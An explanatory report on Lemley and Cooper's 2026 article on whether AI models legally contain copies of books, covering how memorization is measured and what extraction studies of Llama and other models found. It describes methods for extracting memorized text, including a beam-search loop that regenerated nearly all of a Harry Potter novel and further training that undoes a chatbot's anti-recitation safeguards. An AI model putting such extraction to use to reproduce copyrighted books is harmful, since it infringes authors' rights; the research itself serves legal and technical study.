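# When Does an AI Model Contain a Copy of a Book? Lemley and Cooper on "Probabilistic Copies"

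## The paper, its question and the background needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies train these models on huge collections of text that include copyrighted books. Some models can then reproduce long passages of those books, and in a few known cases almost a whole book. US courts have not yet decided whether a model that can do this is itself a copy of the book, even if nobody ever asks it for the text.

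Mark Lemley, a law professor, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, ask in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) when an AI model contains a copy of a book. Their answer depends on the model and the book.

### Three points at which copying may happen

A developer that wants to train a model on a novel obtains a digital version and saves it in a training dataset. Lemley and Cooper note that AI companies concede this first step involves copying and defend it as fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of a work without the owner's permission. Federal judges in California accepted that defence for language models in two cases in 2025.

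Training then turns the dataset into a model, which is a very large set of numbers. At the second point, the question is whether those numbers still contain the novel. The third point comes when a user types a request and receives a page of the novel. That page can infringe even if it differs slightly from the original, because US courts look for substantial similarity rather than an exact match.

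Most plaintiffs challenge the use of works as training data, and a growing number challenge outputs. The largest combined case, against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan, is mainly about training. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted material is fair use, along with related claims. On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. That argument is harder to maintain if a model can contain the text of a work, so the second point has some bearing even on a dispute about training.

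Until November 2025, courts and litigants paid little attention to the model itself. A few early plaintiffs claimed that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation, such as a translation or a film version) of everything in its training data, but courts generally rejected this very broad theory. In the suit by the novelist Richard Kadrey and others against Meta, the judge called it "nonsensical". A derivative work must be substantially similar to the protected expression in the original, and proving that the developer trained on the original is not enough to show that similarity. These rulings left open the narrower question of whether a particular model contains a copy of a particular work. Two European courts addressed that question in November 2025. A Munich court found copies of song lyrics in ChatGPT, and a London court found no copies of photographs in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

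The number of US cases in which the question could arise has grown quickly since then. The website Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which tracks copyright suits against AI companies, counted 56 in its *Updated Map of US copyright suits v. AI (Oct. 24, 2025)* (2025) and 138 by 29 August 2026 in its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). The later figure includes settled and dropped suits, but Lemley and Cooper still put the number pending at more than one hundred. Harfield (2026) reports in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* that plaintiffs filed eight more that month.

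A plaintiff stands to gain a lot at the second point. If a model contains a copy of a novel, then on Lemley and Cooper's reading the developer infringes by creating the model, and a company that downloads the model to its own server infringes by making another copy, unless fair use or some other defence protects them. This is true even if no user ever asks for the novel. If the model holds only information from which the novel could be put together, an output that reproduces the novel may still infringe, but the model itself probably does not.

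### The article and its authors

Lemley is the William H. Neukom Professor at Stanford Law School, and Cooper is an assistant professor of computer science at Yale. They contributed equally to the article, which they first posted on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in July 2026. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal published it in November 2026 (volume 41, starting on page 837).

In a note on the first page, Lemley and Cooper disclose that Lemley used to represent defendants in some of the lawsuits they discuss, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*. He had no clients as of July 2026, and they state that the work reflects no company's views or confidential information. The article does not consistently favour Lemley's former clients. Its clearest example of a model that contains copies is one of Meta's, but the rule Lemley and Cooper would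 prefer as a matter of policy, under which only outputs could infringe, would suit every company that builds models.

Much of the technical evidence also comes from Lemley and Cooper's own research. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), they and seven colleagues measured how much text a range of models had retained from 200 books in Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks that developers have used for training. They tested each book separately because a copyright claim concerns a specific work. Most earlier researchers had estimated an average from random samples of training data, but an average doesn't show whether a model contains a particular book.

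The article has a technical half and a legal half. In the first, Lemley and Cooper describe how a language model encodes information and how researchers can tell that it has retained a particular text. They also warn against settling the matter by comparison with familiar things such as databases or compressed music files. In the second, they apply the definitions in the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress wrote with a more predictable kind of computer in mind. (Anyone looking up a passage should know that the authors refer to the halves as Parts I and II, while the printed headings number them II and III.)

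Lemley and Cooper reach what they call a tentative conclusion: "Some models contain copies of some works under our reading of the statute." So far as they know, no model contains copies of all the works in its training data. They consider this impossible for a model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, because its training data is far too large for it to store without loss. They expect courts to distinguish cases by asking how easily someone can get the work out of the model.

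Lemley and Cooper think that a model can memorize a text without containing a copy of it in the legal sense. In machine learning, a model has memorized a specific piece of its training data when it has encoded that text and therefore gives it unusually high probability. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a transitory time. A model might produce a passage only once in several thousand attempts. Chance could not plausibly account for even that one success, so the model has memorized the passage. Yet Lemley and Cooper think the law would probably recognise no copy there, because the text comes into being only when the model happens to generate it. They use the phrase "probabilistic copies" for works that a model might or might not generate.

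The US Copyright Office took a simpler view in 2025. It reasoned that weights, the numbers that make up a model, are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper remark that the Office cited no case for this.

### From weights to text

The legal argument depends on how a model produces its output, and the mechanism is simple enough to follow without any programming.

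A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights determine the probability it assigns to each token as the next one in a given text. The "70B" in Llama 3.1 70B means that the model has about 70 billion weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of the training text. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

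Lemley and Cooper give the example of a text that begins "The dog barked at the". A trained model may give "cat" a higher probability as the next word than "chair" or "moon", because of how these words occur together in the training data. The model's weights encode this information. A technician can point to the ones and zeros that represent a text file on a disk, but even the people who built a model generally can't say which weights hold a given piece of information, or exactly what the model has retained. This is an unsolved research problem rather than something the AI companies are hiding.

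Lemley and Cooper show how a model generates text using the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". The prompt can end partway through a surname because tokens can be parts of words. Given this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one. The program adds that token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back to the model, which computes new probabilities, and the process repeats. In their run, the top-ranked token had a very high probability at every step, and after a few steps the output matched the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word.

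After "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", the model put nearly all of its probability on the words that J. K. Rowling wrote. English grammar cannot explain this, because many sentences could begin with those names. A model that had learned only the general patterns of English would spread its probability over many continuations.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Small differences in the token probabilities therefore make a large difference over a long passage. If every token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about 0.5%.

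How often the passage actually appears depends on the decoding procedure as well as on the weights. Three procedures matter for the article:

- **Sampling** means drawing the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. After "Harry", the program will sometimes continue with "Potter" and sometimes with "Truman". The same prompt can give a different output each time, and most AI products work in roughly this way.
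- **Greedy decoding** means always taking the single most probable next token. No chance is involved, so the same prompt leads to the same output.
- **Beam search** is usually deterministic too, but it looks further ahead. The program keeps several promising continuations alive at once, extends each of them, discards the weaker ones and finally returns the continuation with the highest overall probability that it has found.

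Greedy decoding and beam search can produce different texts, as an invented example shows. Suppose the next token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The most likely token after A has a probability of 0.5, and the most likely token after B has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a two-token text whose probability is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. Beam search also keeps B as a candidate, so it finds the text that begins with B, whose probability is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. A researcher who uses only greedy decoding can therefore miss a memorized passage that starts with a slightly unlikely word. Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues used beam search to regenerate the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B.

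Output described as deterministic can still vary in practice. Different hardware, or weights loaded at a different numerical precision, can shift the probabilities slightly and so change which token is most probable. Some commercial models also route each prompt to one of several internal components, which adds more variation. Lemley and Cooper report that their Harry Potter result stayed the same across the machines they tried.

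The outputs vary even though prompting doesn't change the model's weights. This makes the legal question awkward, because a model is stored unchanged on a disk, like a file, but the same prompt may produce a memorized passage one time and something quite different the next.

### A model by itself and a model inside a product

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. A researcher can then work with the model directly, choosing the decoding procedure, reading the probability of each token and running the same prompt ten thousand times.

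Most people use language models through products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which the model is one component among several. The company may rewrite or screen a user's request before it reaches the model, and may filter the answer before the user sees it. A filter can block a page of a novel that the model has just produced, but it doesn't change the model's weights. So if ChatGPT doesn't print a chapter when asked, that is weak evidence about what the underlying model has memorized.

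Applying a finding about one model to another is also risky. The version of Llama 3.1 70B that Lemley and Cooper tested is not a chatbot. Meta's separate "Instruct" version has additional training for conversation, which changes the weights. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, and outsiders cannot examine today's leading commercial models in the same way because the companies behind them do not release the weights. Lemley and Cooper stress that memorization differs between model families, between versions and sizes within one family, and between books in a single model. A court deciding about a particular novel and a particular product will need evidence about that novel and that product.

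## Memorization and extraction: how they are measured and what was found in particular books

Nobody can yet read a text directly from a model's weights, so researchers use the model's output, and the probabilities behind it, to infer which texts the model has retained. Their results depend on what they count as retention.

### Four terms

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, wrote definitions for a legal audience because lawyers, judges and scholars were using "memorization" in several senses at once. (James Grimmelmann is a law professor at Cornell.) They distinguish four terms:

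- **Memorization:** a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could recover from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it.
- **Reconstruction:** recovering that copy, by whatever means. Prompting is one way. A future technique for reading text directly from the weights would be another.
- **Regurgitation:** the model outputs an exact or near-exact copy of training data, whether or not the user wanted it.
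- **Extraction:** a user deliberately prompts the model for such a copy and gets it.

Memorization arises during training and stays in the model's weights whether or not anyone prompts the model. Regurgitation and extraction occur in the model's output, so a product's filters can reduce them without changing what the model has memorized.

Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with Google Books. Google scanned whole books, but a search shows only snippets of an eighth of a page, and Google permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one whole page in every ten. The withheld pages are in the database, although no searcher will ever see them. A memorized passage that no prompt brings out is like one of these pages. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because a model does not store text the way a database does.

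A model can produce a recognisable likeness without having memorized a picture. When a user asked ChatGPT for pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England, the image generator DALL·E 3 produced four in which the character was easy to recognise. No such picture existed in the training data, so the model must have combined things it had learned separately. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast this with a photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which researchers obtained from Stable Diffusion by typing only her name. They count that photograph as memorized because the output, though grainier and slightly shifted, was plainly the same image. The Darth Vader pictures might still raise a different copyright problem.

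Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" a little differently in their 2026 article, reserving it for reproduction that the user did not intend. They note that few researchers have studied how often this happens. Nearly all the evidence concerns extraction, so it shows what a determined tester can get out of a model and much less about what ordinary users see.

### From token probabilities to an extraction probability

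The usual test requires a passage the tester already has. The tester splits it in two, gives the model the first part as a prompt, and checks whether the model continues with the second part, called the target. In most of the experiments described here, the prompt and the target are each 50 tokens long, or roughly 35 to 40 English words.

The extraction probability is the chance that one such prompt yields the whole target under a stated decoding rule. The tester calculates it with the product rule from the previous section:

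P(target | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1 to 49)

At 90% per token, this gives the 0.5% mentioned earlier (0.9^50). For a target of 100 tokens, it gives about 0.003%. A model that gives even 0.5% probability to one particular run of 50 tokens has given most of those tokens a very high probability.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count an extraction as successful when this probability is at least 0.1%. This is the 200-book study introduced earlier. It has appeared under more than one title, and the figures below come from its 2026 version. For a 50-token target that just reaches the threshold, the geometric mean probability per token is about 87% (the fiftieth root of 0.001). One token can have a probability of only 10% if the other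 49 average about 91%. Cooper and colleagues say the threshold is high enough to exclude chance matches, a claim the next section examines.

An extraction probability also determines how many attempts a tester is likely to need. At 50%, the passage appears in about half of attempts. At 0.1%, it appears once in a thousand attempts on average, but a tester who makes a thousand attempts has only a 63% chance of seeing it and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Even at 0.1%, if a million users each sent the same prompt, about a thousand of them would receive the passage.

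A tester can calculate the probability that a model will complete a prompt with the book's exact text by running the model once. The tester feeds in the whole passage, prompt and target together, and records the probability the model gives each token of the target, based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the fraction of attempts that would reproduce the target if the prompt were run a very large number of times. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so Cooper and colleagues used open-weight models.

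A target's probability depends on the decoding rule. Cooper and colleagues assumed that a program draws each token at random from the model's 40 highest-ranked tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. Under that rule, a target containing even one token outside the top 40 has a probability of zero.

### Why a single greedy attempt misses memorized text

Many earlier researchers gave the model one prompt, used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, and recorded whether the output matched the original text. This takes little compute but misses a lot of memorized text. If the author's word ranks second at even one position, a greedy test fails every time, while sampling may still produce the passage.

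*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation had a probability of 14.8% and differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%. A greedy test would count the passage as not extracted, even though sampling from the model produces it word for word about one time in seven.

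A yes-or-no test also hides differences between models. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues computed the probability of the famous sentence about "careless people" from the same novel for several sizes of Llama 1. Every size passed the 0.1% threshold, so all of them counted as having memorized it. The 30-billion-weight version had the highest probability, 35.2%, so a tester would need fewer than three attempts on average to get the sentence.

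A passage with a low extraction probability can still be easy to extract. Cooper and colleagues found that beam search can often produce a near-verbatim version of a target in a single attempt, even when its sampling probability is about 0.1%. The number of attempts needed therefore depends on the decoding rule as well as the model, which matters for any legal test based on effort.

### The study of 200 books

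Books3 holds nearly 200,000 books, and Cooper and colleagues tested 200 of them. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including books by writers who sued Meta in the Kadrey case, bestsellers, and some academic titles that team members liked. Earlier versions of the study covered 36 and then 50 books. Because the researchers chose half of the sample themselves, favoring famous titles, the proportion of memorized books in it is not an estimate for Books3 as a whole.

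They ran the test on 14 open-weight models. Ten had Books3 in their training data: nine Llama models from Meta, and Pythia 12B from the research group EleutherAI. The makers of three others (DeepSeek's V1 67B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and Google's Gemma 2 27B) have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Microsoft trained the last, Phi 4, mainly on synthetic text and not on whole copyrighted books, so it served as a comparison.

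For each book, a program takes the first 100 tokens, uses the first 50 as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, and records the extraction probability. It then moves forward 10 characters and repeats the test until it reaches the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping tests. Outsiders usually don't know how a developer divided a book into pieces for training, so Cooper and colleagues tried many starting points to find as much memorized text as they could.

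To summarise a book in one number, they calculate its "extraction coverage", the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one target whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives the coverage of two novels in three models, all trained on both books.

| Model | Book | Threshold 1% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
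| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the study's standard threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the Harry Potter book rises to 96.3%. The same model and book can therefore yield 43% or 96%, depending on how reliably the text has to appear before it counts. Press coverage of the 2025 version used a figure near the bottom of that range, as in Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*. Most of the other 58% is also in the model but comes out less often, though a reader could easily take such a headline to mean that the model lacks it.

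### Two books that came out and one that did not

High coverage does not show that anyone could get the book as continuous text. Each prompt in the sliding test contains 50 tokens of the real book, so anyone using this method to get a novel would already need to have half of it. For the harder passages, they would also have to pick the correct output from hundreds of wrong ones.

Cooper and colleagues therefore tried something closer to real copying. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the opening characters of the first Harry Potter book, and had it continue using beam search, keeping eight candidate texts at a time. The program generated 50 tokens at a time and added them to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 each time it added new ones, so from then on the prompt contained only text the model had generated.

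At the end of a chapter, the model tended to produce the marker that ends a text, so the researchers' program replaced it with the next chapter heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE". The model supplied everything except the opening and these headings. The code was about 100 lines long, most of it standard, and the researchers tried only a handful of settings before it worked.

The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. After minor formatting clean-up, Cooper and colleagues split both texts into words and measured how closely the two lists matched. The score was 0.992, where 1 would mean identical texts. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and italics marking, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

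The model also wrote "Mom", as in the American edition, where the Books3 file has the British text's "Mum". The training data probably also contained text from the American edition, since a model trained only on the Books3 file would be unlikely to change the word consistently. Extraction shows that a text was in the training data, but not which copy the model learned it from.

George Orwell's *1984* gave a similar result. In the sliding test, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage spanned effectively the whole novel, and 54% of it lay in targets that the model had at least a 25% chance of producing on each attempt, which means four attempts or fewer on average. Lemley and Cooper report that the same code, given only the first sentence, produced hundreds of pages of the novel nearly word for word.

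*Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, was also in Llama's training data. Lemley and Cooper prompted the model with the novel's first few sentences, varying the length of the prompt. The model continued in a similar voice, with a narrator who has come back from Hell to Los Angeles, but none of the output closely matched Kadrey's text. The output did include the narrator's name, James Stark, and the name his friends call him, Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt.

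So the model had learned facts about the novel, but these tests didn't find that it gave the novel's sentences unusually high probability. All the coverage figures for this book are below 0.4%, which is consistent with that. The result shows that a book's presence in the training data is poor evidence that a model has memorized it. It doesn't prove that the weights contain none of Kadrey's text, because a different prompt or decoding rule might extract some. The gap between his novel and Rowling's matters in practice because Kadrey sued Meta.

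### How memorization varies

Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues extracted little of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* or Graham Greene's *The Third Man* from any of the models beyond the copyright notice. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the highest coverage overall, coverage is below 2% for most books, although it exceeds 10% for many.

For books between the extremes, measured coverage can depend heavily on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights are the same in both tests, but a longer stretch of the novel makes the exact continuation more probable. Low coverage with 50-token prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book, although high coverage is strong evidence that it has. However, whole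 sections of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prompt length tested.

Larger models usually memorize more than smaller ones, and within the Llama family, newer versions tend to memorize more than older versions of similar size. Both trends are clear in the averages but do not hold for every book. For example, at the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B has higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B (0.26% against 0.12%), though both figures are tiny.

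Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are similar in size, but their coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* is about 49%, 4% and 6% respectively, so size can't explain the differences between companies. Part of the gap may come from which books each company used, which Cooper and colleagues can't check for DeepSeek or Qwen. But they find large differences even for books such as *Harry Potter*, which the evidence suggests all of these models were trained on in full. They conclude that choices made during training strongly affect memorization. For instance, removing duplicate passages from the dataset is known to reduce it.

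Duplication is also the most likely reason famous books are easier to extract. Copies, excerpts and quotations of a bestseller appear all over the internet, so a model is trained on the same sentences many times. *Memorization* (2025), a separate study of extraction from books, reports that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity. It also found high rates for several books, but again not for all.

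The same effect operates within a single book. The seven largest models in the 200-book study all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain passages widely quoted online. A model could learn those lines from websites without being trained on the novel. Recovering only a book's best-known sentences is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained on the book itself.

These measurements exclude chatbots, which receive additional training partly meant to stop them from reciting. *Memorization* reports that more training can undo this protection in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 while changing only a tiny fraction of the weights. If such a small change brings a passage back, the chatbot had probably retained it. Lemley and Cooper also note that researchers have obtained long passages of copyrighted books from commercial systems.

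### Why an average says little about one book

Average rates of memorization are low, and companies defending copyright suits often cite them and call memorization a rare bug. Cooper and colleagues drew three samples from Books3, each with 40,000 passages from 4,000 books, and tested 13 models on them. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, with about 0.6% of passages reaching the 0.1% threshold. Phi 4 had the lowest, below 0.2%.

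This average is a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorized. Suppose there are 200,000 books of equal length, and a model has memorized 1,200 of them in full and nothing from the rest. A random sample would give an average of 0.6%. The average would be the same for a model that had memorized 0.6% of every book, about two pages of a 300-page novel, and so contained no complete book. Llama 3.1 70B fits neither case exactly, but its average of 0.6% is compatible with memorizing effectively all of *1984*.

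General estimates also depend heavily on how researchers obtained them. Lemley and Cooper note that published figures for the share of training passages a model memorizes range from 0.1% to 10%. Another widely reported result is that a family of models has a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight. Researchers derived that number from small models trained under special conditions, and Lemley and Cooper warn against applying it to commercial models. Even with an accurate figure for total capacity, a court could not determine from it which books a model had memorized.

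The study shows that a model that can produce a whole Harry Potter book can't do the same for most other novels, so the result for one book is a poor guide to the rest. Models differ from one another just as much. Grimmelmann, who has worked with several of the researchers, told Understanding AI that there are "really striking differences among models" in how much exact text they have memorized.

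### Counting near-verbatim copies

All the probabilities so far, apart from the comparison of the complete Harry Potter text, are for output that matches the target exactly. Output that differs by one comma does not count, although a reader would hardly notice the difference and copyright law is less strict.

The passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much an exact test can leave out. Cooper and colleagues list three continuations from Llama 1 13B, each of them Fitzgerald's text or a very close variant:

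| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Greedy output, with small differences from the book | 14.77% |
| Exact text | 14.31% |
| Another close variant | 6.71% |
| Total | 35.79% |

Counting only exact matches gives a probability of 14.3%. Adding the two variants raises the total to 35.8%, which is a minimum because other, unlisted variants may add more. This prompt will therefore produce the passage, or something almost identical, more than one time in three.

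To measure near-verbatim extraction, a researcher has to decide how closely an output must match the original. One common measure of the difference is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the original. The near-verbatim extraction probability is then the sum of the probabilities of all outputs within a chosen limit, such as five changes.

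Computing that sum directly is infeasible. For a 50-token target and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing just two replacements produces more than a trillion possible texts. Nearly all of them are nonsense with almost no probability, but the program can't rule them out without checking them.

Researchers could instead run the prompt many times and count how many outputs are close enough, but this is slow. If the true probability of such an output is 1%, they need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and thousands more to estimate the probability accurately. At 0.1%, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 attempts for a single passage, and one novel can contain tens of thousands of overlapping passages.

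Cooper and colleagues reduce the computation required with a modified form of beam search. The program keeps 20 partial texts at a time and extends each with only the 40 tokens that the model ranks highest. When the texts are as long as the target passage, the program selects those close enough to the original and adds up their probabilities. If a model has memorized a passage, the original and its close variants are among the most probable continuations, so the search is likely to find them.

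The total is a guaranteed minimum for the true figure, because every text the program counts is a different possible output with a known probability. The search takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts, compared with the 100,000 that reliable sampling can require. In one test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, this time with Llama 2 7B, the search gave a probability of about 1%, which was 89% of the estimate the researchers obtained from 10,000 random attempts. Twenty random attempts produced no match.

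With this method, many more passages count as memorized. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of tested Wikipedia passages that reached the 0.1% threshold rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57%. For some passages, the exact text had a probability of zero, but its close variants had a combined probability of more than 85%.

A single different word can make an exact-match test miss a memorized passage. If a tester's edition has "Mum" and a model has learned the same sentence with "Mom", the exact target may have almost no probability even though the model produces the rest of the sentence nearly every time. The coverage figures for the 200 books are based on exact matching, so they probably understate how much of those books the models can reproduce in a form readers would recognise as the same text.

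## When an output shows that the text is in the weights

The coverage figures above count a passage as memorized if a model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. This method needs justification, because an output can match a book for reasons other than memorization. A language model writes fluent English on almost any subject, so it will sometimes produce a published sentence it never saw in training. Anyone can also make a chatbot print a page of a novel by pasting the page into the prompt.

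### The argument and its premises

The argument from output to weights has three premises:

1. The output matches a long passage of the original.
2. The prompt does not supply the passage.
3. The same procedure does not reproduce similar text that was missing from the training data.

If all three hold, the weights must encode the passage, because nothing else could have supplied it. Besides the prompt and the weights, an output depends only on the decoding procedure, which contains no text from any book and whose random draws do not favour Rowling's words over anyone else's.

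Coincidence can reasonably explain a short match but not a long one, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. Suppose a model was not trained on a passage, but the passage is easy to predict and the model gives each token a probability of 70%. It will match 10 tokens in a row about 3% of the time (0.7^10) and 50 in a row about twice in 100 million attempts (0.7^50).

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, test the second premise with the deliberately extreme prompt "Repeat after me". In an example they take from Cooper and Grimmelmann, ChatGPT correctly repeats both a quotation from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which was probably in its training data, and some newly written prose, which was not. The researchers ran the same test on the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B with 3,000 passages of each kind, and the success rates were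 equal. A tester who had tried only the training passages could have reported a high rate of "extraction" when the model was just copying from the prompt.

Prompts that seem more reasonable can lead to the same mistake. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a test in which a program searches for any prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. If the program finds a prompt shorter than the sentence, the sentence counts as memorized. The test succeeded on a much-quoted line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated that result with Llama 2 13B, then got the same result with a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. The test therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, although it may well have.

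Another objection, which applies to the whole argument, is that a match between a model's output and a book is just luck. On this view, a model can produce any text given enough attempts because its output is partly random, just as a monkey hitting typewriter keys would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare.

Plain sampling gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the size of that probability matters. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would match a given 50-token passage with a probability of about 1 in 10^225, so no experiment would ever produce a match that way. Cooper and colleagues add that random typing is the wrong comparison, because a good model produces grammatical, sensible prose even when it has memorized nothing relevant. Showing memorization therefore takes stronger evidence. The passage has to be much more probable than other fluent prose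 of the same kind, and a tester can learn its probability only by measuring it.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

The third premise requires that measurement. A tester runs the same procedure on passages from the training data and on controls, which are comparable passages the model cannot have seen. The model can't have memorized the controls, so any matches among them must come from something else, such as predictable wording or a prompt that reveals the answer. Cooper and colleagues call this a matched comparison. It needs no special rule against "repeat after me" prompts, because with those prompts the controls score as highly as the training passages, and the comparison gives no evidence of memorization.

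Their first experiment used Wikipedia and the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced exactly the next 10 tokens, and then the next 50.

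| Length of target | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test flags passages the model never saw. At 10 tokens, the model completed 377 of the 5,000 training passages, but also about 90 of the controls. A researcher who tested only training passages would attribute all 377 to memorization, although the model completed the controls at roughly a quarter of that rate without having memorized them. The comparison doesn't show which of the 377 are coincidences.

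At 50 tokens, the model completed 37 training passages and one control. Inspection showed that the model had probably seen that control before, so the true completion rate for unseen text is lower than 0.04%. Contaminated controls make the test stricter because they raise the threshold that other passages must meet.

With generation probabilities instead of greedy decoding, a tester can choose how strict to be:

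1. Calculate the probability of each control passage and rank the controls from highest to lowest.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of false positives, such as 0.1%.
3. Find the matching place in the ranking. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, it is the fifth-highest score.
4. Count a training passage as memorized only if its probability is higher than that score.

This works because an unseen passage, drawn in the same way as the controls, would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. Statisticians call a test of this kind conformal. In general, for N controls, the tester computes

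p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

and claims memorization when p is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate. With 5,000 controls, p can't fall below 1/5,001, so anyone who wants a guarantee stricter than about 0.02% needs more controls.

A 10-token passage counted as memorized only if its probability was above 95%, while a 50-token passage needed a probability of only about 0.0009%, or one chance in 112,000. The longer targets gave fewer matches but revealed more memorization. After subtracting a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues estimated from the 50-token targets that the model had memorized 2.64% of the training passages, compared with 1.06% from the 10-token targets.

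The guarantee covers only one passage at a time, so a tester who checks thousands should expect some false positives. It also depends on choosing controls that resemble the training passages but were not in the training data. As with any failed extraction, a passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorized.

### Four pairs of books

A false-positive rate for Wikipedia is of little use to a novelist who sues over one novel. To test individual books, Cooper and colleagues paired four titles from Books3 with books that the same authors published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In two of the pairs, both books come from the same series, so they share characters and parts of the plot as well as the author's style.

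They used Llama 3.1 70B to calculate the probability of every overlapping 50-token passage in both books. They then used the highest probability of any passage in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. They first had to remove quotations from the newer books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data.

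The thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21, which over 50 tokens is an average probability of about 29% to 38% per token. These are the highest probabilities the model gave any 50-token passage of the unseen books, even those about characters from its training data. The table gives the share of each older book in passages above that book's threshold, and the share that remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

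| Book | Above the threshold | At least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | one passage | – |

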